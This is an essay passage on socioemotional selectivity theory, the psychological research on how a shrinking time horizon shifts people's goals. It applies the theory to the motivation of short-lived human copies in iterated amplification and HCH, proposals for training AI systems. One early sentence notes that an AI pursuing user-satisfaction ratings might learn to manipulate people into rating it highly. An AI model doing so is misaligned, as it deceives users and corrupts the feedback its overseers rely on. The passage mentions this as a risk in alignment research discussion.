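# Socioemotional selectivity theory: how little time left changes people's goals, and what that implies for short-lived human copies

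## What the theory says, and why it matters for short-lived copies

Socioemotional selectivity theory (SST), which the Stanford psychologist Laura Carstensen developed in the early 1990s, describes how people's goals change with the amount of time they believe they have left. Researchers often test it by asking people to make an imaginary choice. In *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, Jiang and Carstensen (2023) gave American adults a choice roughly like this one. You have half an hour free and nothing pressing to do, and you have decided to spend it chatting online with someone. You can pick only one of three people: a close relative you have not seen lately, a new acquaintance you seem to have a lot in common with, or the author of a book you have read.

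Choosing the relative serves an emotionally meaningful goal, one whose benefit a person feels while pursuing it. Choosing the acquaintance or the author serves a knowledge goal, such as learning, exploring or meeting new people. The acquaintance might become a friend, and the author might say something that proves useful in a year, but a person has to be around later to get most of these benefits.

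The best-known statement of the theory is *Taking time seriously. A theory of socioemotional selectivity* (1999), by Carstensen, Derek Isaacowitz and Susan Charles. They sort social motives into these two classes and argue that people who see their time as open-ended put knowledge first, while people who see it as limited put emotion first. In this theory, age matters only because older people usually have less time left and know it. So a 25-year-old who suddenly had little time left should choose much as an 80-year-old does, and an 80-year-old who expected decades more should choose like a younger person. Psychologists have tested both predictions, using the half-hour choice among other measures.

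Stanford's *Research Overview*, a summary by Carstensen's own laboratory, describes a core set of goals that operates throughout adult life and includes attachment, control, practical needs and emotional gratification. The relative importance of each goal changes with the time horizon (how much time a person believes is left, in life or before some other ending). So the theory implies that somebody with little time left will more often choose what matters emotionally now over curiosity when the two compete, not that they lose all curiosity.

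An experience can be emotionally meaningful without being pleasant, such as sitting with a dying friend. Carstensen, in *Emotion in the Second Half of Life*, denies that aging adults are "budding hedonists" who seek out only the people who make them feel good. But researchers have mostly studied something narrower. In *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, Fung and Fung (2024) reviewed the empirical articles published since 1992 and found that the most common version of an emotionally meaningful goal was a preference for the positive over the negative. Another was closeness to other people. We can't learn whether hard, dry work can ever count as emotionally meaningful from a study that equates meaning with pleasantness.

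### Where the theory came from

Carstensen was trying to explain what gerontologists call the paradox of aging. Older people have smaller social networks than younger people and face more illness and bereavement. Yet, as Jiang and Carstensen recount, they are on average in better mental health and report higher emotional well-being. This is a paradox because, if company is good for people, having less of it should make them less happy.

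Two earlier theories had interpreted the shrinking networks differently. In 1961 Elaine Cumming and William Henry proposed disengagement theory, which holds that older people and society inevitably withdraw from each other, so having fewer contacts is natural and acceptable. Activity theorists held nearly the opposite view. They argued that people age better when they stay active and keep up their social lives, so a smaller network is a loss that a person should try to make up for.

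Carstensen argued that people narrow their networks on purpose. She points out that they start seeing less of acquaintances and focusing more on a few relationships early in adulthood, long before frailty or retirement could explain the change. The contacts that remain are the emotionally significant ones. If she is right, the disengagement theorists correctly saw that contact declines but misread the motive, while the activity theorists focused too much on the number of contacts and too little on which ones people kept. Her account would also explain the good mood, since people should feel better day to day when they spend a larger share of their time with those they love and a smaller share on contacts that might be useful someday.

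To test an explanation of this sort, psychologists need to measure perceived time separately from age. They call a person's sense of the future as open or limited "future time perspective", and usually measure it with the Future Time Perspective scale, a ten-item questionnaire by Carstensen and Frieder Lang. *Generativity across adulthood*, a study of people's concern for society and nature, gives some of the items in English. One is "Many opportunities await me in the future". Two others are about whether most of a person's life is still to come and whether they feel they are running short of time. People rate each item from 1 (very untrue) to 7 (very true).

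To score the scale, researchers reverse the last three items, which express a limited future (a 6 becomes a 2, a 7 becomes a 1), and then average all ten. High scores mean an open future. Somebody who answers 3 to each of the first seven items and 6 to each of the last three scores 2.7, which indicates a rather short horizon. No cutoff separates a limited future from an open one, so a score is informative mainly when compared with other people's scores, or with the same person's at another time. Chu and Carstensen (2022) acknowledge in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* that the scale has not always behaved as the theory predicts.

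### Iterated amplification

SST grew out of research on old age, but its argument about time doesn't depend on how old people are or whether they have years or hours left. It therefore bears on a case from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems try to do what their operators want, in which a simulated copy of a person exists only long enough to answer one question.

The duplicate comes from an attempt to solve a problem in training AI systems. Developers train them partly on human feedback, which is only as good as the judgment behind it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) worried about tasks too large for any one person to judge, such as setting economic policy or choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. One could build the transit system and see how well it worked, but each result would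 take ten years. One could also train on something easy to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but an AI system that pursued that measure hard enough might learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

Their proposal, iterated amplification, starts with a human expert, H, and an AI model, X. H receives a question too hard to answer alone and asks X a subquestion that would help. H uses X's answer to choose the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds writes an answer to the original question. The developers then train X to predict the answers that H and X reach together. This makes X a slightly better helper, so their next joint answers are better, and the process repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which Amp(M) is the procedure of a human answering a question with access to a model M, and developers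 keep training M to imitate Amp(M).

At first X answers at random and gives H no useful help. X then learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can use these to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers in turn. Since asking a person every time would be expensive, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and what H would conclude. This model stands in for H during most of the training. The system therefore learns H's working habits, and it has no outside standard of a good answer to correct them. The goal is implicit in how H splits the question and weighs the answers to the subquestions.

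For the transit system, the first split is predictable. It asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The questions further down are drier. The one about cost leads to how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, and then to estimating interest rates on the debt that would pay for the project, which is work that has little to do with trains.

### HCH and the copy's situation

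HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is the limit of amplification, assuming perfect imitation. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano offered this as the best way then available to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

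We can also build HCH up in steps. Let level 0 be Hugh answering alone, level 1 be Hugh with access to level 0, and level *n* be Hugh with access to level *n* − 1. HCH is the limit as *n* grows without bound. The tree is useful only if each Hugh contributes something. In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver noted that if Hugh passes on every question unchanged, the result is an infinite tower that never does anything. A sensible Hugh splits up only the questions he can't answer himself. Given a conjecture to prove, he might see that three lemmas would be enough and send each one to a separate copy. One copy may find its lemma easy and return a proof. Another may split its lemma further, or report that it made no progress.

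Ought, a research organization that studied how people break tasks into parts, described what one copy would see. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives each human worker a workspace with a question at the top, a space for the subquestions asked so far and their answers, and a place for the reply. Suppose the question is 351 × 5019. The worker asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. A last subquestion adds these to 5,019, and the worker replies 1,761,669. A different copy handles each subquestion in the same kind of workspace. The copy that multiplies 5,019 by 50 doesn't know about the larger problem or why anyone wants it solved, and its work ends when it replies.

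The work can be even more abstract. Ought proposes replacing parts of a question with numbered pointers so that the tree can handle material too long for any one worker to read. The worker then sees "What is #1 * #2?" and can open a pointer or pass it along unopened. In another variation, a worker is asked only what action somebody should take in context #1, where the context is a nest of pointers that may eventually lead to single letters. Every worker is told to return whatever would most help the person who asked, so the purpose is cooperative, but the worker never meets that person.

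The design doesn't fix how much time each copy gets, and people have discussed different amounts. Ought assumes 15 minutes. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, treats the time per human as a parameter and uses an hour as the example. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, discusses copies that run for at most one cumulative day. Another commenter on the post, cousin_it, also suggested a day, with ten queries per person and ten levels, and asked what such a tree could do.

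If every copy in that tree used all its queries, there would be about 1.1 billion copies, and together they would do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that they could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that a day isn't long enough for anyone to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for a person inside the tree. Christiano did not reply in that thread. The question about a typical day is close to the one that SST raises.

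No copy experiences more than its own allotted time, however large the tree is. Harth's version freezes each human while the copies below work, so answers seem to arrive at once. Ought also finds it simplest to assume that answers come back immediately. Real workers would have to wait, so Ought prefers to pause the clock and give the next step to someone else, who relies on the notes in the workspace. The worker who asked a subquestion may therefore never see the answer.

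### An ideal, and how far anyone has got with it

Nobody can run HCH, because it requires an unlimited number of exact copies of a person, and no such copies exist. It serves as an ideal for trained models to approximate. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, training ends with an agent that "approximates" an exponentially large team of copies of H. The developers discard the tree of subquestions after training, and the agent may learn to solve the whole problem differently from how the team would.

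In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, Alex Zhu describes HCH as an endless tree of humans in boxes but tells readers not to take the humans literally. In the systems Christiano had in mind, each box would hold an AI assistant trained to be cautious about whether it is really helping. A finding about human motivation would therefore apply most directly to HCH with a person in every box, less directly to a model that has learned to imitate what such a person would do, and perhaps not at all to an assistant whose motives come from somewhere else.

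The experiments in the 2018 paper did not test motivation, because no person took part in the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues chose five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and wrote a program to split them up in place of a human. The method learned these tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It called on the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. This is decent evidence that the training loop is stable, but Christiano and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether people can break down interesting real-world questions.

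AI researchers still cited and taught iterated amplification in 2025. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on training models with rewards they generate themselves, cites the 2018 paper. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, teaches the method in its online textbook, with an example in which one model finds relevant medical studies, another summarizes them, and a team of experts reviews the result. The experts are ordinary professionals with careers ahead of them, and short-lived human copies remain a thought experiment as of late 2026.

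The thought experiment makes an assumption about motivation. Christiano and colleagues argue that coordinating copies of X should be easier than managing a team of people, partly because the copies are trained only to solve the problem they are given, so nobody has to worry about incentives or conflicting preferences. That is reasonable for X, but not for a copy of Hugh, who would start his fifteen minutes with all of Hugh's attachments and motives. Ought notes that one wrong reply in the middle of the tree can spoil the final answer if the workers above are not careful. Lapses of motivation would not average out as they might among different people, because the copies are all the same man in much the same position. If one of them loses interest in the interest-rate question, the others who receive similar questions probably will too.

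The designer also chooses whether the copy knows its position. Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Christiano's post, asked whether the Hugh at the *n*th level knows that he is at that level. A copy who believed he was the original Hugh, with an ordinary life waiting after work, would have no reason to feel short of time. It is hard to say how a copy who knew the truth would view his own ending, but if he took "the future" to mean his own, he would score near the bottom of the Future Time Perspective scale.

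Answering a subquestion about interest rates looks like an unusually pure knowledge goal, because all of the benefit comes later and goes to somebody else. SST implies that people tend to neglect such goals when time is short. But the copy might care a good deal about helping, and then the same subquestion could be the most meaningful thing available to him. Would a copy who knows he has minutes or hours keep working on an abstract subquestion? With no copies to study, the only evidence comes from human beings whose time was short, or who believed or imagined that it was.

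## Why little time left should lower the value of learning

Information is useful mostly because it improves later choices, so it is worth less to somebody who has few choices left. Suppose a woman is working in a town for a limited number of days and eats lunch out. Her usual café always serves a meal she rates 6 out of 10. When a new place opens, she thinks there is a 20% chance that its meals rate 10 and an 80% chance that they rate 2, and she will know which after one visit.

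On average, that first visit yields 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, which is 2.4 less than the café. If the food is bad, she goes back to the café and loses nothing more. If it is good, she switches and gains 4 at every later lunch. The probability of good food is only 0.2, so the visit gains her an expected 0.8 per later lunch, and she needs three later lunches to recover the 2.4. On her last day she can't use what she learns, so trying the new place loses her an expected 2.4. With four lunches in all she breaks even, and with five or more the new place is the better bet. With ten, trying it first gives her an expected total of 64.8, against 60 from the café alone.

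Suppose she can have lunch with a close friend instead. She enjoys the friend's company during the meal, so the last such lunch is worth as much to her as the first, whereas trying a new restaurant becomes less valuable as her days run out. *Age and Time Horizons Are Associated With Preferences for Helping Colleagues* (Shavit, Chi and Carstensen, 2023) gives this difference as the theoretical reason for the shift that SST describes.

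But some learning is also enjoyable while it happens. Barbara Fredrickson and Carstensen ran into this complication around 1990, when they developed the choice among three social partners. As Shavit and colleagues recount, volunteers sorted possible partners by similarity, and the exploratory ones unexpectedly formed two groups: people rich in information, such as a teacher, and people who might be rewarding later, such as an acquaintance with a lot in common. Both groups rank the same under SST, so researchers pool them in their analyses. The lunch arithmetic fits the acquaintance better than the teacher, because a fascinating conversation can be worth having on the last day. If people with little time make fewer exploratory choices, we can't tell from the pooled figure whether they have lost interest in ideas or only in relationships that might be rewarding later.

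### The Horizon task

Researchers call the choice between a familiar option and an unknown one the explore-exploit dilemma. Robert Wilson and colleagues tested whether people explore more when they have more choices left, using a gambling game called the Horizon task (*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*, 2014). A player faces two slot machines. One pays more on average, but the payouts vary, so it takes several plays to find out which. The experimenters dictate the first four plays. In some games they make the player try one machine once and the other three times, so the player knows less about the machine tried once. The player then gets either one free choice or six, and knows in advance how many.

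*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that a player with one choice left can't benefit from anything that choice reveals. A player with six left can have good reason to try the lesser-known machine early. Researchers concentrate on the first free choice because players in short and long games have had the same chance to learn by then. They express how much players value information as an "information bonus", the number of points a player in effect adds to the lesser-known machine's average. According to Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, the best possible player would add 0 points with one choice left and 3 points with six. If the well-known machine has averaged 50 points and the other 48, that player chooses the well-known machine in a short game and the lesser-known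 one in a long game.

Real players shift in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues concluded that people explore both by deliberately seeking information ("directed" exploration) and by choosing more erratically ("random" exploration), and that they can control both. Phelps and colleagues had 298 younger and older adults play 144 games each, and in both age groups the information bonus was larger when six choices remained than when only one did. The younger players picked the better machine less often on the first free choice of a long game than on the only free choice of a short one, giving up points for information. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* reported a similar pattern in another game of this kind, and *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* reported it again in 2026. With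 longer to go, players chose the best-looking option less often and tried unfamiliar ones more.

It is less clear that players are calculating anything. Younger adults' information bonus is often larger than the optimum. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* worked out which styles of play earn the most and found that directed exploration had no effect on earnings in the Horizon task, either with its own payouts or with another team's. Players may be bringing in a habit from ordinary life, where information is usually worth more when there is time to use it. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that people's directed exploration was related to how steeply they discount future rewards, so the habit seems to be related to how a person regards the future.

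This is good evidence that people seek less information when they have fewer chances to use it, and that they adjust within minutes. But the game offers no emotionally meaningful alternative, and a player with one choice left still goes home afterward and keeps all the points.

### When somebody else collects the benefit

The lunch calculation likewise assumes that the woman who tries the new place will be the one eating there later. Suppose it is her last day, but colleagues who are staying on will follow her advice. Let *M* be the total number of lunches they will eat, and let *w* be the weight she gives to one of their lunches relative to one of her own. She still loses 2.4 by trying the new place, but the visit now brings a weighted gain of 0.8*wM*, so it is worthwhile when *wM* is greater than 3.

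If she cares about their lunches as much as her own (*w* = 1), four of them are enough. If she cares a tenth as much (*w* = 0.1), it takes more than 30. If she doesn't care at all, no number is enough. If she also has *m* later lunches of her own, the condition becomes *m* + *wM* > 3, so the more she cares about other people's lunches, the less it matters that her own future is short.

These figures hold only if her colleagues would never try the new place unprompted. If one of them would go the next day anyway and tell the others, her visit spares that person the 2.4 and gives the group one extra lunch with the information, worth 0.8. The total benefit to the group is then 3.2 however long they stay, and she should go only if *w* is above 0.75. A person with no future therefore has much more reason to explore when nobody else will.

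A copy in HCH is in roughly the same position as the woman on her last day, though his *M* could be far larger if his answer helps to choose a transit system that thousands of people will ride. The calculation alone predicts that he will keep working if he gives enough weight to the people his answer reaches, believes that it will reach them, and believes that nobody else is answering the same subquestion. If he thinks only of the copy directly above him, *M* is 1, and with stakes as small as a lunch, the work wouldn't be worth the trouble even if he were completely unselfish.

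How much weight people give to others depends on who the others are. *Older adults across the globe exhibit increased prosocial behavior* reports a survey of many countries in which older adults gave more than younger ones to hypothetical national charities but less to international ones. SST also allows for benefits to others, though mainly to relatives. Reed and Carstensen (2012), in *The Theory Behind the Age-Related Positivity Effect*, argue that natural selection could have favored a turn toward emotional goals late in life because those goals typically benefit kin. In humans and some other mammals, for instance, grandchildren are more likely to survive if they have grandparents around. That argument gives a reason to expect a high *w* for a grandchild, but no reason to expect one for a stranger at the top of a tree of subquestions.

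### What people come to want

The woman in the example wants a good lunch throughout her stay, and only the number of lunches she has left changes. SST makes the stronger claim that what people want changes too. Carstensen and Reynolds (2023) point out that economists and psychologists have traditionally treated people's time preferences as stable, and argue that preferences change as the time horizon shrinks. If they are right, the woman skips the new restaurant on her last day partly because she can't use what she would learn there, and partly because she cares more about whom she eats with than she did in her first week.

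To include this in the formula, let *e* be the extra enjoyment or meaning she feels during the visit itself, compared with lunch at the café. She should go when *e* + 0.8(*m* + *wM*) is greater than 2.4. If nothing else changes, a shorter stay weakens the case for going only by lowering *m*, which is the value-of-information argument. SST adds that feelings in the moment start to count for more relative to later benefits. This change strengthens the case for going if the visit feels worthwhile, but weakens it if the visit feels like a chore, which makes *e* negative.

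To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to hold the information's usefulness fixed while varying how much time people think they have. The Horizon task comes close when people of different ages play it, since everyone gets the same number of choices. In the study by Phelps and colleagues, older players sought less information even with one choice left, when it could no longer help anyone. That might reflect a change in what they want, but it might equally reflect the mental effort of exploring or a dislike of uncertainty. Shavit and Carstensen (2020) also found, in *Age Associated With Preference for More and Emotionally Meaningful Information*, that older people wanted more information when deciding how to spend their time.

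Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023), in *Older Age Is Associated With Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, note that there is no evidence that older people are quicker to take a small sum of money now over a larger one later. We would expect them to be if a short future simply made people impatient. In the paper's own study of 120 people aged 22 to 96, age was related to how people discounted future benefits when deciding how to use their time, but not when the reward was money. This looks more like a change in what people want from their time than like general impatience, although people of 25 and 85 differ in many ways besides the years they have left.

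If the copy is only calculating that he has too little time to use what he learns, convincing him that other people will use his answer should be enough to motivate him. If his wants have changed, he may accept that the answer matters and still prefer to spend his fifteen minutes thinking about his daughter.

### Seven kinds of emotionally meaningful goal

Whether such a change would pull him away from the work depends on which goals count as "emotionally meaningful". Fung and Fung found seven types of goal given that name in the studies they reviewed. The last column of the table is a rough judgment about the copy, not part of their review.

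| Type of goal | What becomes more important | Would a dry subquestion serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-hedonic | The positive over the negative | Only if he enjoys the work |
| Pro-closeness | Emotional closeness in relationships | Hardly, since he never meets the person who asked |
| Prosocial and generativity | Contributing to others | Yes, if he believes it helps |
| Social | The social side of life in general | Probably not |
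| Emotional | The emotional side of life in general | Probably not |
| Self-maintenance | Goals that are rewarding in themselves and fit the person's sense of self | Yes, for somebody who likes solving problems |
| Meaningfulness | Whatever has meaning | It depends on what he finds meaningful |

These goals can conflict, as closeness and pleasantness do at a deathbed, so two researchers could observe the same choice and disagree about whether it supports the theory. In *Aging and attention*, Fung, Lu and Isaacowitz tried to separate the two by showing people happy and unhappy faces, after making some of the faces emotionally close to the viewer. They concluded that meaningfulness may matter more to older adults than whether an expression is positive or negative. If so, the most common definition in the literature is not the best one.

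The last type in the table causes a different problem. If whatever a person chooses near the end counts as meaningful because they chose it, no choice could contradict the theory.

*Future Time Perspective* (2018), a commentary from Carstensen's laboratory, reports that the earliest version of SST had a third class of goals, concerned with a person's self-concept. The researchers dropped it because they could not distinguish those goals empirically from emotionally meaningful ones. Suppose the copy keeps going because he thinks of himself as a man who finishes what he starts. The original theory would have put that motive in the third class, but the present version would presumably count it as emotionally meaningful. That would make persistence at dull work compatible with SST, but it would also make the theory's prediction about the copy less definite.

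### Generativity, and what would refute the theory

The goal that best fits the copy's work is generativity, the psychologist Erik Erikson's term for the wish to nurture and benefit those who come after. Researchers disagree about whether it belongs on the list. Fung and Fung include it, but Isaacowitz, Freund and colleagues (2021), in *Age-related changes in the role of social motivation*, mention it alongside the growing priority of emotional goals, as though it were separate. *The impact of older employees' generativity on job dedication* (January 2026) argues from SST that generativity makes older employees more dedicated to their work by making it feel more meaningful.

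Generativity is hard to classify because it partly fits each of the theory's two classes of goals. Someone who teaches a younger colleague a skill may feel good about it that same afternoon, which makes teaching look like an emotionally meaningful goal. But the colleague uses the skill for years, perhaps after the teacher has died, so teaching also resembles a knowledge goal whose benefit goes to another person.

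As a result, researchers have drawn opposite predictions from the same theory. Nikitin and Rupprecht (2023), in *Exposure to Nature Is Related to Generativity*, assumed that people with a short future choose more emotionally significant goals, and that these goals focus on generativity. A year later, *Generativity across adulthood*, apparently based on the same 115 people, proposed instead that a short future could hinder generativity because its benefits are so distant. Both papers reported that contact with nature was more closely linked to generativity among people who saw their future as limited, though the later paper reported this only for those aged 40 and over. Contact with nature may strengthen a goal that these people already favor, or it may make up for a motive that they are losing.

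*Generativity across adulthood* provides more direct evidence. Future time perspective was almost unrelated to generativity (a correlation of 0.07) before the researchers adjusted for other factors. But older people scored higher on generativity and saw less time ahead, which could hide a relationship between the two. After adjusting for age, education and contact with nature, the researchers found that each extra point on the seven-point future scale went with about 0.43 points more generativity, so people who saw more time ahead than others their age tended to care more about future generations. The sample was a small group of volunteers in and around Vienna. They answered both questionnaires at one sitting, so the study can't show which attitude caused the other. A review of workplace studies, *Future Time Perspective in the Work Context*, found that workers who see an open future have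 stronger growth motives, as SST predicts, but that the results for generativity were less consistent.

Whether the Vienna result counts against SST depends on whether generativity is defined as an emotionally meaningful goal. If it is, the result is evidence against the theory, because people with less time should have cared more about it. If it isn't, the result is no surprise, but researchers can't then cite generous older people as support for SST. *Are Older Adults More Prosocial Than Younger Adults?*, for example, gives SST as one reason to expect more helping in old age, on the grounds that helping serves emotional goals. Either definition would be reasonable if researchers adopted it before seeing the data and kept to it.

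Shavit and colleagues came closer to that standard. They told some of their 555 American workers that their contract would expire in a few months and that, although they had another job lined up, a chapter of their life was ending. The workers then chose between helping a colleague, a project that might advance their own career and one that might take the company in a new direction. The researchers had classed helping as the emotionally meaningful option, and ratings from a separate group of 99 people agreed. Workers who were told their contract would expire were less likely to choose helping than workers who were told nothing about time, although the researchers had predicted that workers of all ages would prefer to help.

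The prediction failed, and the lunch arithmetic suggests one explanation. The workers had a new job to go to, so a project that advanced their careers would still benefit them there. In an earlier report of the experiment, *Age and Occupational Time Perspective Are Associated With Preference for Helping Others*, Shavit and Carstensen (2019) say that the shift away from helping was indeed toward career advancement. One could also reconcile the result with the theory by arguing that helping a colleague stops being meaningful once you are about to leave, but that would change what counts as meaningful after the result was known.

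The researchers stated their prediction differently in the two reports. In the 2019 abstract, they wrote that they expected a longer time horizon to make people of all ages prefer helping, but in the 2023 article they wrote that they expected it to make people prefer the future-oriented projects. The 2019 wording may be a mistake, since only the 2023 prediction follows from the theory.

Researchers can also change how they measure time. In *What's time got to do with it?* (2024), Carstensen and colleagues consider recent evidence against the idea that perceived time influences emotional well-being. They argue that existing questionnaires fail to capture how much more people value their time as it runs out, and they offer a new scale meant to capture this. They may well be right, and they also call for more theoretical precision. But if researchers can revise both the measure of time and the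 list of meaningful goals after a result that contradicts the theory, very little could refute it.

A fairer test would be to ask people well in advance which goals are meaningful to them, then see whether those goals gain priority when their time becomes short. If they don't, SST is wrong about those people, whatever their goals are. For generativity, researchers could also keep the task the same and vary only the number of people it benefits. Someone who cares about the outcome should work harder for three hundred beneficiaries than for three, because *M* is larger, while someone who mainly wants the feeling of helping might work just as hard for three.

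## Comparing older and younger people

The easiest way to test SST is to compare people of different ages. Researchers need only one session with each volunteer, and the volunteers don't have to be ill or imagine anything. But 75-year-olds differ from 25-year-olds in their health, their memory, the world they grew up in and how long they expect to live. A copy of a 35-year-old would share only the short time horizon with old people. We can therefore use an age difference to learn about the copy only if having little time left causes that difference.

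### Friends, relatives and acquaintances

In their first study of social partners, Fredrickson and Carstensen gave 80 people aged 14 to 95 cards describing possible companions, such as a sibling or a sales representative, and asked them to group the cards by how similar it would feel to spend time with each one. Older people separated companions more by how they expected to feel in their company, and younger people more by whether the relationship had a future. The researchers didn't ask participants whom they preferred, so participants had little reason to give the answer the researchers hoped for. However, the way people sort cards may not match how they choose companions.

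In *Social and emotional patterns in adulthood* (1992), Carstensen studied people's actual social lives. She used transcripts of interviews with 28 women and 22 men, conducted over 34 years from adolescence into middle age, to rate how often they saw six types of social partner and how close they felt to them. From early adulthood on, they saw acquaintances less often and their spouses and siblings more often. They also saw their close friends less often, but felt increasingly close to them.

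Because she followed the same people throughout, differences between generations can't explain the change. But the narrowing began when most of them could expect to live for decades. People in their twenties and thirties marry, have children and take demanding jobs, and any of these would leave less time for acquaintances, whether or not they felt that life was short. An early start is also consistent with SST, because people should change gradually as their time horizon shrinks. The interviews fit both explanations about equally well.

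Later research describes much the same pattern. Liao and Carstensen (2020), in *Age-Related Social Selection and Its Associated Emotional and Cognitive Costs Across Adulthood*, report that familiar partners make up a larger share of older adults' networks than of younger adults'. Bae, Jeon and Walker (2022), in *Future Time Perspective, Priority of Social Goals, and Friend Networks*, summarize a study in which people wrote down three important events every day for 14 days. Older people recorded 2.12 times as many events related to emotional goals as younger people did. However, both groups recorded more emotional events than events related to gaining knowledge. Even young people evidently don't put knowledge first, so the age difference is one of degree.

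*The ecology of ageing in wild societies*, a review, lists chimpanzees, yellow-bellied marmots, red deer and killer whales among the species in which older animals seem to become more selective about their company. Marmots presumably don't know how long they have left to live. If they become choosier anyway, some of the human pattern may have a cause that doesn't involve thinking about the future.

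The review also lists macaques, but *Social network shrinking is explained by active and passive effects* found that wild macaques' networks shrank with age without the animals becoming more selective. So a smaller network alone is not evidence of selectivity. The better evidence in Carstensen's interviews is that people felt closer to friends they saw less often, which we wouldn't expect if they were simply withdrawing.

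### The positivity effect

The positivity effect is the tendency of older people, compared with younger ones, to attend to and remember positive material more than negative material. SST attributes it to emotional goals, since people who care more about how they feel now have more reason to look at a happy face than a fearful one. Reed and Carstensen count scores of replications and some studies that found no age difference. According to *The relationship between attentional processing of emotional information and personality*, a later meta-analysis by Reed and colleagues suggested that the effect develops gradually over the lifespan, though researchers had not yet checked this for attention.

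Some of the change with age looks like a weaker response to bad things. *Age-related positivity effect in emotional memory consolidation* describes recordings of a brain response that reflects how strongly an image engages attention. The response to negative images is smaller in older people than in younger people, while the response to positive images stays about the same across adulthood.

*Selective Control of Attention Supports the Positivity Effect in Aging* (Sasse, Gamer and colleagues, 2014) found evidence against the idea that older people focus on positive material because an aging brain handles unpleasant material less well. The researchers showed younger and older people several images at once and measured where they directed their attention. The older people who focused most on the positive images and ignored the negative ones had better control over their attention. If decline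 caused the effect, it should be strongest in people with worse control. The effect was also larger for images that related to the viewer personally.

Even so, researchers disagree about the cause. As *Depression and emotion regulation strategy use moderate age-related attentional positivity bias* explains, older people may be better at managing their emotions, or may prefer to pay attention to things they find satisfying. Experimenters have also tried to produce the effect with time-horizon primes. Success would be better evidence for the role of time than any age difference.

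Older people's preference for positive material is less evident when a task requires people to remember everything. *The Impact of Affective Information on Working Memory*, a meta-analysis of tasks in which people hold material in mind for a short time, found that older people were slightly more accurate with emotional than with neutral material. The correlation with age was 0.17 for negative material and 0.15 for positive, so their accuracy showed no sign of a preference for positive material, although they responded faster to it.

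In *Evidence for an Age-Related Positivity Effect in Metacognitive Confidence Judgments*, Sanders and Berry (2020) had 85 people study lists of words and predict which they would remember. Older people were more confident about positive words than about others, but the age difference in what people recognized didn't clearly depend on whether the words were positive or negative. With only 85 people, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

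A subquestion about interest rates is neither pleasant nor upsetting, so the positivity effect does little to predict whether a copy would work on it. The effect would matter more if the copy found his own situation distressing, because turning away from negative thoughts might help him concentrate. SST's other claim, that knowledge goals lose priority, is more relevant to him.

### Looking things up before a decision

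If older people care less about gaining knowledge, they should gather less information before making a choice. Shavit and Carstensen note that earlier researchers had found this but attributed it to older people saving mental effort. That explanation doesn't involve how much time people think they have left, and it would apply equally to a tired 30-year-old.

To separate the two explanations, Shavit and Carstensen studied how people choose to spend their time, a decision that should matter more as time gets scarcer. They asked 262 people aged 18 to 93 to imagine being invited to one of four activities, and gave them a grid of 12 cells. Some cells described how emotionally meaningful the activity would be, and others described how useful it would be later. People could read as many cells as they liked before saying how interested they were.

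Older people read more cells of the grid than younger people did, and they more strongly preferred the cells about emotional meaning. But they remembered less of what they had read, so the grid was presumably harder work for them. If older people avoided information because it is tiring, they should have read fewer cells.

This is good evidence that older people don't avoid information in general. But they could use this information immediately, to decide how to spend their own time, whereas a copy asked to estimate an interest rate would be gathering information for a decision that someone else will make after he is gone. The invitation in the study was also imaginary, so nobody actually gave up an afternoon because of what they read.

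Older people also seem to prefer a different kind of search when nothing depends on the result. *Curiosity across the adult lifespan* (Whatley, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people could look for information on various topics. Compared with younger adults, older adults preferred learning more about one topic to exploring new ones. A copy needs the same narrow focus because he gets only one subquestion. But he doesn't choose the topic, and an older person who likes to read more about a favorite subject may not want to read about an assigned one.

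### Curiosity in general and curiosity about a question

Psychologists distinguish trait curiosity, a lasting tendency to seek out knowledge, from state curiosity, the momentary wish to know a particular thing. A retired teacher might seldom look for new subjects but still want to know the answer to a quiz show question. State curiosity matters more for a copy, because he starts with a question and doesn't need to look for one.

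Research on trait curiosity mostly supports SST. Whatley and colleagues cite several studies in which older people had less trait curiosity. In one of them, Li Chu, Jeanne Tsai and Helene Fung linked the difference to a stronger sense that the future was limited and to how important people thought curiosity was. Other studies found that trait curiosity rises with age, or rises and then falls, but some of these included few people over 65.

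Whatley and colleagues measured both kinds of curiosity in the same people. They recruited 2,000 adults through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded some for reasons such as looking up answers, giving an age that didn't match their birthday or being bots, which left 1,218 people aged 20 to 84. To measure trait curiosity, they asked people to rate from 1 to 4 how often ten statements, such as "I enjoy exploring new ideas", applied to them.

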